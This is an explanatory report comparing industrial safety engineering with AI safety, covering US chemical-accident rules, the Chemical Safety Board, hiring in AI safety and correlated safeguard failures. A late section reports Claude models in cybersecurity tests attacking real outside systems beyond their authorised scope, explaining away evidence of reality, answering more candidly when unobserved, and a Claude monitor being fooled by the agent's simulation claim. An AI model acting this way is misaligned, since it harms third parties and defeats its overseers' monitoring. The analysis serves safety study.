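The EPA also wants to stop requiring plants to report why they rejected certain safety recommendations. It worries that a hazard-analysis team might avoid calling an idea a "recommendation" if rejecting it meant explaining the decision to the government. That is plausible, and it would hurt the frank discussion these teams depend on. The plant would still have to keep its reasons on file, and its workers could ask to see them.

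EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $235 million to $242 million a year. White House officials reviewed the draft for almost four months, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. EPA extended the original 45-day public comment period in a March notice, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

Members of the steelworkers' union protested in Washington that month. One of them, Phil Stagg, a process safety specialist at a union branch, warned that scrapping the 2024 rule would put "profits over safety", according to Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*.

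In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule by the end of the year. In late September the environmental law group Earthjustice, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, still described the changes as a proposal.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board criticised the proposal as "a significant step backwards", but the Board's own future is uncertain. Congress created it in 1990 and modelled it on the agency that investigates plane crashes. The Board can't issue rules or fines, but according to Earthjustice, the EPA must carry out its recommendations or explain why it won't.

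The Board has made more than 1,000 recommendations with fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told Mountain State Spotlight that OSHA and the EPA mainly look for broken rules (also in WTOP News, *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters*, 2026). The Board can also look at tired workers, poor maintenance or a change of management, even if no rule covers them. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the Board found that plant operators had communicated poorly and that the company had postponed maintenance.

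Safety engineers have a stronger claim to a seat on the US Chemical Safety Board than on any of the AI panels. The law provides for five members with demonstrated knowledge of accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, toxicology or air pollution regulation. Knowledge of air pollution regulation can also qualify people who have never worked in a plant. Catherine Sandoval, a member until July 2025, is a law professor.

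Three of the five seats were vacant in the spring of 2026. On May 26, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview in Congress, wanted the vacant seats filled by people with "real trades experience".

President Trump had already proposed eliminating the Board's funding, as he had tried to since his first term. The White House argues that the Board duplicates work by the EPA and OSHA. Congress had refused each time, but a House bill would have cut the budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. In June, soon after the Longview disaster, a House committee approved $14 million instead. The full House, the Senate and the president still had to agree, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard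 Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

### Britain and the European Union

The EU's main law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III Directive of 2012. It requires operators of the most hazardous sites to write a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows that they have taken the necessary precautions. Operators must also consult the people who work at the site, including long-term contractors, when they draw up an internal emergency plan. Contractors do much of the maintenance at many plants, and may know better than the permanent staff which equipment is faulty.

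The directive also requires a site's safety management system to cover employee involvement, but it doesn't prescribe a hazard-analysis team as OSHA does. A company could hire consultants to write most of its safety report, though it would have to name the organisations involved.

Britain adopted the directive through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 and kept them after leaving the EU. Since the 1970s, recognised unions in Britain have also been able to appoint safety representatives, who can inspect the workplace and investigate complaints during paid hours.

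Nine months after the Texas City explosion, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. Its gauge had stuck, and the separate high-level switch didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. The vapour exploded early on a Sunday morning, injuring 43 people but killing no one. Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors knew about the problem and sometimes freed the gauge themselves, but they didn't always record the fault.

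The British authorities then worked with the industry's trade associations and the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, on new standards for fuel depots. They published the standards in 2009, the year the American steelworkers walked out of the committee run by API. The British unions had more reason to stay than the steelworkers did, because regulators helped write the standards and could use their existing powers to press depots to follow them. One standard calls for large petrol tanks to have overfill protection that is independent of the gauge, and for depots to test it regularly.

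## Why are there few safety engineers in AI safety work?

Nobody has published a count of how many people in AI safety previously worked as safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power, aviation or fuel storage. A rough estimate for 2025 puts the field at the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 in technical work and 500 in other roles, but it groups them by current work, not previous career. Even thirty former safety engineers would be easy to notice in a field this small. But the evidence that they are scarce comes from a few membership lists, such as the UN panel's, and from what people in AI safety and safety engineering say.

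A few safety engineers have taken part in AI safety work. Heidy Khlaaf has audited safety-critical software for drones and nuclear power plants, and she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code, at OpenAI. These details come from her biography at the AI Now Institute, her current employer and a research group critical of the AI industry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explained to a conference of Britain's AI Safety Institute how engineers make critical systems such as aircraft flight controls safe.

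### Two fields with different starting points

In *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), Francis Rhys Ward explained the fields of safety engineering and AI safety to each other's researchers. He had worked on a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems and was moving to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values.

Safety engineers usually start with a particular system, such as a robot that works beside people in a factory. They set safety requirements for it and collect evidence that it meets them. AI safety researchers started with machines that didn't exist yet. One of their classic examples is a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, and which stops anyone from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Maintenance records from existing machines don't help much with that problem, so the researchers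 turned to decision theory and game theory.

Ward's post is a short overview by one researcher, with no measurements, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives much the same account of where AI safety came from. It traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of human extinction rather than accidents at work.

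There seems to be no study of how often AI safety researchers and safety engineers write papers together, so it is harder to say whether the two fields have since moved closer. The closest study, by Roytburg and Miller, compares AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with problems such as biased hiring software. They analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of the links between co-authors were within the same field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics.

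The study shows that two groups can study the same models, publish at the same conferences and still rarely work together. None of the 12 conferences was on safety engineering, so the study can't show how far apart safety engineers and AI safety researchers are. But safety engineers often publish elsewhere, so they may have even less contact with AI safety researchers than those two groups have with each other.

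AI safety researchers use engineers' ideas. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk, applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to loss of control over AI. Researchers also write safety cases for AI models, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these differ significantly from established methods. An AI company can use safety cases without hiring anyone who has written one for a working plant.

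### Research that already looks like engineering

Some researchers dispute the idea that AI safety is a separate field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred camera image that a model might misread. Others covered monitoring AI systems, defending them against attacks, or keeping robots from doing damage while they learn.

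*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar see this research as a natural extension of older safety work. A researcher who makes a model handle bad data has much the same aim as an engineer who makes a pump controller handle a faulty gauge.

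The review is good evidence of what researchers publish, but weaker evidence of who works in the field. It left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on advanced AI appears, so it probably makes the field look more like ordinary engineering than a job applicant would find it. It also left out papers about only one narrow application, so it may have missed some research by safety engineers, who usually work on one system at a time. And a professor of machine learning can write an excellent paper on faulty sensors without ever having been responsible for the safety of a real system.

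Kasirzadeh also argues that the focus on extinction sidelines safety and systems engineers. The review supports her view that public debate overlooks a lot of practical research, but it doesn't show that anyone has kept the engineers out.

### Doubts on both sides

In 2026 a systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines described talking to several AI organisations. They preferred ordinary computer science and remained seriously sceptical that systems safety applied to their work, despite the engineer's experience of designing safety cases and attending police-led investigations of failures. The engineer also campaigns about the risk that advanced AI poses to human survival.

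The engineer asked why systems safety engineers weren't taking part, and suggested three answers. Their methods might not work for advanced AI, the engineers might have explained those methods badly, or AI companies might think safety means testing what a model can do.

The engineer also criticised other safety engineers, saying that many assume their existing methods will transfer easily to AI and many refuse to accept that AI is a serious risk. The engineer thought AI safety researchers were right to reject the assumption that these methods transfer easily, but that some also rejected everything the profession knows about independent checks and accountability.

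This is one person's experience, so it can't show how many AI organisations share these doubts. The engineer would also benefit if AI companies valued systems safety more. The engineer's criticism of colleagues is more persuasive, because the engineer had nothing obvious to gain from it.

Another specialist had made a similar complaint in August 2024 on a system safety mailing list. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, the writer said that only one or two of the people they knew working on AI standards had any experience of AI before they started. The writer compared this to telling people how to build a compiler, a program that translates computer code, without understanding how to analyse a programming language. An AI company would have good reason to doubt engineers like these.

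Some AI researchers have also misunderstood safety engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, found that some had applied methods meant for hardware parts that fail at random to software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. She blamed the isolation of the two communities from each other and said that much of what safety practitioners know is unwritten. If she is right, AI companies could learn more by working with these engineers than by reading their manuals, but a company that thinks the methods are irrelevant has little reason to try.

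### Whom employers trust

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they looked for people who could work independently almost at once. They relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of qualifications, interviews and even publications.

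The refinery engineer who would probably have failed the EU panel's test of "proven scientific impact" would have trouble here too, because her best references would come from plant managers whom people in AI safety don't know. The interviewees wanted more people with good research judgement, experience of large software projects or, for policy jobs, experience of government. They didn't list safety engineering among the missing skills.

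MATS describes its findings as impressions rather than statistics, and it interviewed fewer people about policy jobs than about technical ones. But the findings are probably the best evidence for any of the explanations, because they come from people who make hiring decisions. They also show how a field could have few safety engineers without anyone being prejudiced against them.

There is also some testimony of prejudice. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in American government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were a poor fit for AI because they were too "rigid and rule-bound". The worker heard this in general conversations and in discussions of particular projects, not in applications for specific jobs, and objected that people in public health constantly tackle new problems without enough information.

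That is one person from another profession, so it doesn't show how often safety engineers face the same attitude. The employers who told MATS they wanted people with government experience evidently don't all share it. But people could easily make that mistake about someone whose job involves permits and signatures. In the butane tank example, the team found the real danger only because an operator admitted that her shift was ignoring the rules.

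### The dispute over the word "safety"

Khlaaf also argues that AI companies have changed what "safety" means. Many AI researchers use the word for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. To a safety engineer, that is only a requirement for the system to do its job. An AI system might fill a petrol tank exactly as fast as the owner wanted and still let a cloud of vapour drift off the site. Safety engineers work on hazards like that one.

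By 2025 Khlaaf's criticism had become sharper. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They object, for example, to Google DeepMind's proposal to use a safety case to help set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays within that limit. A company that sets its own target decides how much risk other people must accept.

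They make a similar complaint about the term "red-teaming". In computer security, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use it to mean trying to make a model produce harmful answers, which tests the model but not the people who are supposed to respond.

Khlaaf and Myers West were writing mainly about military AI, but the dispute could affect who sits on other bodies. If a minister asks for "safety experts" and everyone takes that to mean people who test AI models, the minister may appoint a panel of machine-learning researchers without noticing that safety engineers are missing. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* argues more generally that how people define a discipline affects who counts as an expert and gets a say in public debate.

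The claim about companies has some independent support. In *What is Safety?*, Zou, Lima and De (2026) studied the public statements of leading AI companies and concluded that the way these companies talk about safety strengthens their legitimacy. But this is evidence about language, and nobody has shown that a safety engineer lost a job or a committee seat because of how companies talk about safety.

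Others besides the companies changed what "safety" means. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare AI safety with the older engineering idea of safety, which mainly concerns harm to health, property and the environment. They found that the word had come to cover injustice, human extinction and milder harms such as emotional distress. They think this happened partly because the technology changed, since older machines couldn't hold conversations that made lonely people dependent on them. Governments and charities also wanted a broad definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked for an "expansive" one in 2023.

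Fearnley and Habli work at York, a centre of traditional safety engineering, but they take no position on whether the change is good overall. They think a broader definition could improve safety cases by making developers say which harms they have considered.

According to the notes for a 2026 podcast interview with Khlaaf, Computer Says Maybe's *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf*, the industry is instead trying to "redefine and shrink" her field. Both claims could be right, because companies can talk about more kinds of harm while offering weaker evidence that they have prevented any of them. A broad definition also leaves less room for engineers, since a panel of 40 that has to cover bias, children's rights, extinction and power stations may have few seats left for experts on power stations.

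### Pay, location and time

Changing careers is difficult even for people whom AI organisations would welcome. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, found that many policy jobs require people to live in Washington or Brussels. Some also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. Researchers usually enter the field through fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One fellowship involved six months of full-time work in the San Francisco Bay Area.

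A refinery engineer might have to leave a secure job and move her family for an AI safety fellowship, with no guarantee of work afterwards. Other experienced professionals have described doing unpaid or badly paid work to get started in the field. One went through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Pay is less of a problem in senior posts such as OpenAI's head of preparedness, but few people enter the field at that level.

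A safety engineer whose employer only buys AI could keep her job and join a standards committee, but the employer would have little reason to pay for her time.

These obstacles also affect lawyers, civil servants and doctors, and nobody has measured whether they affect safety engineers more. The review cites an analysis of vacancies advertised by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies required computer security skills. Security specialists can move into these jobs more easily than safety engineers can, because many already work in software and live near the companies. Still, AI companies evidently look outside their own field when they think they need the expertise, so their doubts about safety engineering probably matter more than the cost of moving to San Francisco.

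## How much of what safety engineers know applies to frontier AI?

AI companies can use most of what safety engineers know about checking whether an organisation's protections work, for instance by testing barriers and bringing in outsiders, without adapting it. The companies have good reason to doubt engineers' methods for predicting when a machine will fail, because those methods depend on facts about the machine that nobody yet has for a frontier model.

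### What the methods assume

To do a hazard analysis, a team needs to know what the equipment is for and roughly how it works. The team that studied the butane tank had drawings and could go through them part by part. There are no drawings like that for a frontier model. Its developers can see every number inside it, but they can't divide it into parts with separate jobs and known failure rates, and users give it tasks the developers never considered. A team could still analyse one use of a model, such as a test on a closed network, because people designed the network and know what they want from the test.

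A safety case also needs a stated use and evidence with a known link to the claim. If a technician tests the tank's high-level switch every month, an engineer can calculate how likely the switch is to fail when the tank overfills. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a test may still comply with the next one, because the wording is different or because the model behaves better when it detects a test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that doubts about such a case may depend on each other, so a reviewer who settles them one at a time could reach the wrong conclusion.

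Independent review requires far fewer assumptions about the technology. The reviewer needs access, relevant knowledge and the freedom to deliver bad news. In October 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). This meets the need for access, but reviewers who work so closely with a company may find it harder to stay independent of it.

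Incident reporting depends on someone noticing the incident and on the lesson staying true. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report about a cracked bracket can help mechanics for years. AI companies replace their models within months, so a report about one model's odd behaviour may not apply to the next. Lessons about test set-ups, staffing and alarms should last longer.

Authority to stop work is useful only if stopping is possible, quick enough and safer than carrying on. Stopping is often safer for AI companies than for refineries, because pausing a training run mostly just costs money, while shutting down a refinery unit can itself be dangerous. But an AI agent can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it, and a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

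### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson's work offers the broadest argument that safety engineering applies to AI. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it and the pressures on them, and holds that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI. They argue that a model's score on a safety benchmark can't show that the system around the model is safe, because the score, like a valve test, describes one component. They also think the technology industry has many of the habits that preceded past disasters, such as constant rush and reluctance to pass on bad news.

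If Leveson is right, it matters less that nobody fully understands a frontier model. Engineers don't fully understand control-room operators, but they still design plants in which one operator's mistake rarely kills anyone.

A common objection is that engineers need a specification. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who spent about six years at an engineering firm, explains that the firm's engineers knew exactly what each device should do in every situation that mattered. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI system meant to found and run an innovative company, because the system would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of.

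One reader replied that Leveson's methods don't require a full specification, because engineers can list the outcomes they want to avoid and then the conditions that make those outcomes possible. For the petrol tank, they need to prevent petrol from reaching the ground, whatever the filling system is meant to do. The physicist had already answered a similar point in the essay, saying that nobody knows how to ensure that a very capable AI system obeys even a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law". The list of forbidden outcomes therefore helps most when something other than the model can enforce it.

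Bloomfield and Rushby reach much the same conclusion from their experience of critical software. They divide the engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings, decide what it should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, build it and verify it against the requirements, and set out the whole argument in a safety case.

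The safety case depends on all seven steps. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that machine learning makes the sixth and seventh difficult, because nobody knows in enough detail how a trained model works. General-purpose models make the first five difficult as well, because the developer doesn't know where customers will use them.

They still want AI companies to attempt the process, and their main recommendations are about how to do so without a fixed use or a full understanding of the model:

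- **Work through representative uses.** A company should take several likely applications, including ordinary ones, and carry out the whole process for each. The frameworks they examined concentrated on worst cases.
- **Put guards around the model.** A guard is a simple, thoroughly checked device or program that keeps the system within safe limits. Reactor protection systems monitor a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and needn't follow everything in the core.
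- **Plan for recovery.** Before a release, the company should ask how much harm could happen before anyone noticed that the decision was wrong, and whether it could undo the damage.
- **Look for reasons to say no.** Whoever writes the safety case should record every doubt about it, and someone should write the case against release.

Guards are the most practical of these ideas, but they work only where checking a result is easier than producing it. The separate switch on a petrol tank can stop an overflow regardless of why an AI controller left the valve open, but no equally simple device could check whether a model had given a scientist honest advice.

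They also write that no modern aircraft has crashed because a system failed to meet its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong, as they were for the 737 MAX, whose engineers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. An AI company that puts nearly all its effort into testing whether a model meets its own rules could similarly overlook flaws in the rules.

### Decades of records, or benchmarks

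The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* in December 2025. The author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, explains that industrial engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their processes, while AI developers have benchmarks.

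A refinery that has run 200 similar pumps for 20 years has 4,000 pump-years of records. If seals leaked 40 times in that period, each pump leaks about once a century on average. An engineer who understands what wears out the seals can also estimate the effect of pumping a hotter liquid. An AI benchmark gives the share of test questions that a model got right, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate the number of harmful failures per year of use from that score.

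The reviewer also worries about hidden failures, such as a flat spare tyre. Safety engineers look for them by testing rarely used equipment, which can't learn to evade the tests. But if developers train an AI model to pass their tests for deception, they may make the problem worse, because the model may learn to deceive people without failing the tests rather than to stop deceiving them.

But the reviewer doesn't think these difficulties excuse AI companies. By the author's rough estimate, a well-run oil company routinely accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single hazard will kill one person. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% to 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction. The author admits that the comparison is crude, because the survey covered the whole field rather than one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits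 of AI. The survey also records opinions rather than actual failures. But even if the experts overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the chance of killing everyone would be at least 1 in 20,000, which no refinery operator would accept.

The reviewer concludes from the lack of data that nobody should start an operation whose safety they can't establish. Mature industries take the same view. A company might draw the more usual conclusion, that the old methods don't fit and it should carry on with its own. The physicist agrees in the essay that engineers' methods are nowhere near ready for very advanced AI, but calls them "the bare minimum" for building something that has to work the first time.

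### Attempts to adapt risk assessment

Other researchers have tried to change the methods to fit AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of the nuclear industry's method but gives up much of its precision. The assessor starts with what a model can do, what it knows, which tools it can use and which parts of society it could affect. She traces each of these to the harms it could lead to, then works backwards from those harms to the conditions that would allow them. For example, a model that writes persuasive messages might do little damage until someone connects it to thousands of email accounts, so she would have to consider the two together.

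The AI assessor then puts each risk into a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, and writes down her assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The refinery engineer would find much of this familiar, since industrial assessors also round their estimates to the nearest factor of ten. But the engineer would base her bands on maintenance records, while the AI assessor would have to rely largely on judgement.

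*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 project on cyberattacks that produced more definite results. The researchers divided each type of attack into steps and used past data to estimate the risk without AI. They then collected estimates of how much a model with a given benchmark score would help the attacker at each step. AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled, in some cases by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them make more attempts or letting less skilled people take part. A bank could use this breakdown to decide which step to defend first, even if it didn't trust the estimate of total risk.

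Nobody can properly check the total. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the disasters that these AI risk models are meant to predict haven't happened, and few people have documented the near misses. Some of the estimates also came from language models standing in for experts. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge all of this, to their credit, since several of them helped develop the methods they are criticising.

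They also found that most current risk models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, which they say is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A risk assessment with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked, and there is seldom enough evidence to estimate even a few of the links.

### Why similar safeguards fail together

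Suppose a company has two protections against dangerous actions by a model, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a trick that works on both, also defeats the pair in one demand in 500. The combined rate is then 0.002 + (0.998 × 0.0001), or about 0.0021, which is once in 476 demands and 21 times the rate for independent failures.

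Improving the protections or adding more hardly helps if they all share a weakness. If the company makes both protections ten times more reliable against ordinary failures, the pair still fails about once in 500 demands, and adding a third protection with the same weakness leaves that rate about the same. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten independent safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten, would all fail together only once in ten billion times. With a shared cause like the one above, they would all fail together about once in 500 times.

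Long before language models existed, Leveson and John Knight tested whether programs that different people had written from the same specification would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes recent versions of the experiment with AI. In one, researchers gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

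The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. The experiments tested programming and other ordinary tasks, so they don't measure how often two AI safeguards would miss the same dangerous action. But a company that uses one language model to watch another shouldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, even if the two come from different developers. It would gain more from a protection that works differently, such as a network with no route to the internet.

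### The Claude tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The outside company Irregular had built the test environments. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, each with a different model. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

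Ordinary safety practice has an answer to each of the failures in the way the companies set up and ran the tests.

| What went wrong | Ordinary practice that deals with it |
|---|---|
| Nobody confirmed that the test environment was cut off from the internet | Test every barrier before starting |
| The instructions didn't say which systems the model could attack | Put the limits of a hazardous job in writing, as maintenance permits do |
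| Runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and no live monitor stopped them | Install an alarm that halts the process and reaches a person |
| One model tried eight times to quit an impossible task, but couldn't | Provide a stop that always works |
| An incident in January went unnoticed until August | Review records routinely for near misses |

The model's attempts to quit would probably have bothered a plant operator most. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task. It looked for other targets and attacked a real machine only after it failed to quit.

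Anthropic did use its own authority to stop work. On July 23, after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing old tests and halted all its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything. In August the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists new rules for its testers, who must check that the test environment is isolated before every test, state what is off limits, confirm that the task is possible and monitor the model as it works.

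Anthropic believes a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, which makes them look like ordinary accidents. In July the company called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but it changed its mind in September after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, but its later account is more believable because it is less flattering than the first. METR is investigating the incidents independently.

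The reruns help to separate faults in the set-up from faults in the models. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clear written limits might well have prevented that incident. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

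Mythos 5 is the hardest case for ordinary safety practice. It explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and in Anthropic's reruns, clearer evidence made little difference to its behaviour until that evidence was unmistakable. The model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration was not to blame that time. Isolation is also less useful outside a laboratory, because many customers want an AI agent that can use the internet.

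Safety engineers have also dealt with people who knowingly break rules. The shift at the butane tank knew the rule and had its reasons for bypassing the switch, but the team could ask the operator and get a straight answer. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its replies, so investigators can't rely on its answers alone.

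Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and found that one monitor could fail for the same reason as the agent. This monitor, itself a Claude model, reads an agent's reasoning and actions afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also accepted the agent's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half. But it would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm it had done. An engineer might therefore want two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't. A single misleading explanation would be less likely to fool both, though they would still share some weaknesses if both were Claude models.

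Even the model's behaviour had a cause that a plant engineer would recognise. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. The company worried that these exercises made the model lazy and released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now says that omitting the exercises was a mistake, and has found that more training of this kind reduces biased reasoning.

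US chemical plants have to assess a modification, including the removal of a protection, before they make it. Such a review might not have changed Anthropic's decision to drop the exercises, since the evidence for them was weak at the time. But someone would have had to write down what the exercises protected against and what would provide that protection instead.

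## Do practitioners improve safety rules or weaken them, and what has been proposed for AI?

The argument for involving practitioners in writing safety rules is that they know how people really do the work and how protections fail, so a rule they help to write prevents more accidents or costs less to follow. The argument against is that they also bring the interests of their employers, who would have to pay for the protections, so the rule ends up cheaper for the employer and less safe for everyone else. If that happens often enough, it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public.

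Both arguments can apply to the same piece of work. In 2025 the trade association for aircraft repair stations and another industry group sent the FAA a draft revision of one of its orders. *How Aviation Professionals Can Maintain Public Engagement When Executive Agencies Disengage* (AviationPros, 2026), written by two people who work for the association, describes such efforts as "often doing the agency's work for it." Repair stations probably know better than FAA officials where an order confuses people, but they are also affected by how it is revised.

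The ideal study would compare accident rates under rules written with and without practitioners' help, but nobody seems to have done one. Existing studies test parts of the question, mostly in finance, medicine and ordinary workplaces.

### Officials who may want a job in industry

US law bars senior federal officials from contacting their old agency about its business for a year after they leave, but only if their salary was above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who hopes to become a lobbyist therefore has a reason to earn slightly less than that.

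Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, looked for this pattern in the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. In 33 agencies, suspiciously many employees earned just under the limit. The researchers estimate that about half the staff of these agencies respond to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to keep their future job options open.

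Their best evidence about cause comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The restriction didn't apply to its staff until 2014, and the bunching below the limit began that year. SEC lawyers above the limit, whose prospects outside government had just worsened, then stepped up their enforcement. Their prospects worsened because the law changed, not because of anything they chose, so the hope of a job in industry seems to have been making them lenient. The researchers also found that a typical agency with bunching imposes 8.9 fewer rules than others, but this is weaker evidence because such agencies differ from the rest in many ways.

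*SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (Treasury & Risk, 2012) reports on an older study of 336 SEC lawyers that points the other way. Those who later joined firms defending clients against the SEC had been more aggressive in office, for example in naming chief executives as defendants. Law firms may well want to hire the lawyers who were hardest to defend against. But ambitious lawyers might both enforce harder and get better jobs, so the study can't show that the prospect of a job made anyone tougher. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) concludes from its own data that the effects vary with the agency and the later job, and that restrictions should vary too.

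This evidence is about officials who leave for industry. A refinery engineer who joins a regulator at 55 and retires there has little of that incentive, though she may still sympathise with her old colleagues. The studies also measure rules and enforcement rather than accidents.

### How advisers with financial ties vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug. Members disclose their finances, so researchers can compare their votes with their financial interests. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

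Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour (odds ratio 1.49). The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on advisory boards only for that company. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, the chance would be about 60% for a member of the first group and about 83% for a member of the second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

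The researchers couldn't assign the ties at random. A company may invite doctors onto its board because they already like its drug, in which case their votes reflect their opinions more than its money. Still, the result for members with several ties suggests that depending on one company is worse than having ties across the industry.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence that committee members' ties affect their votes. The link was much clearer among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of supporting the product.

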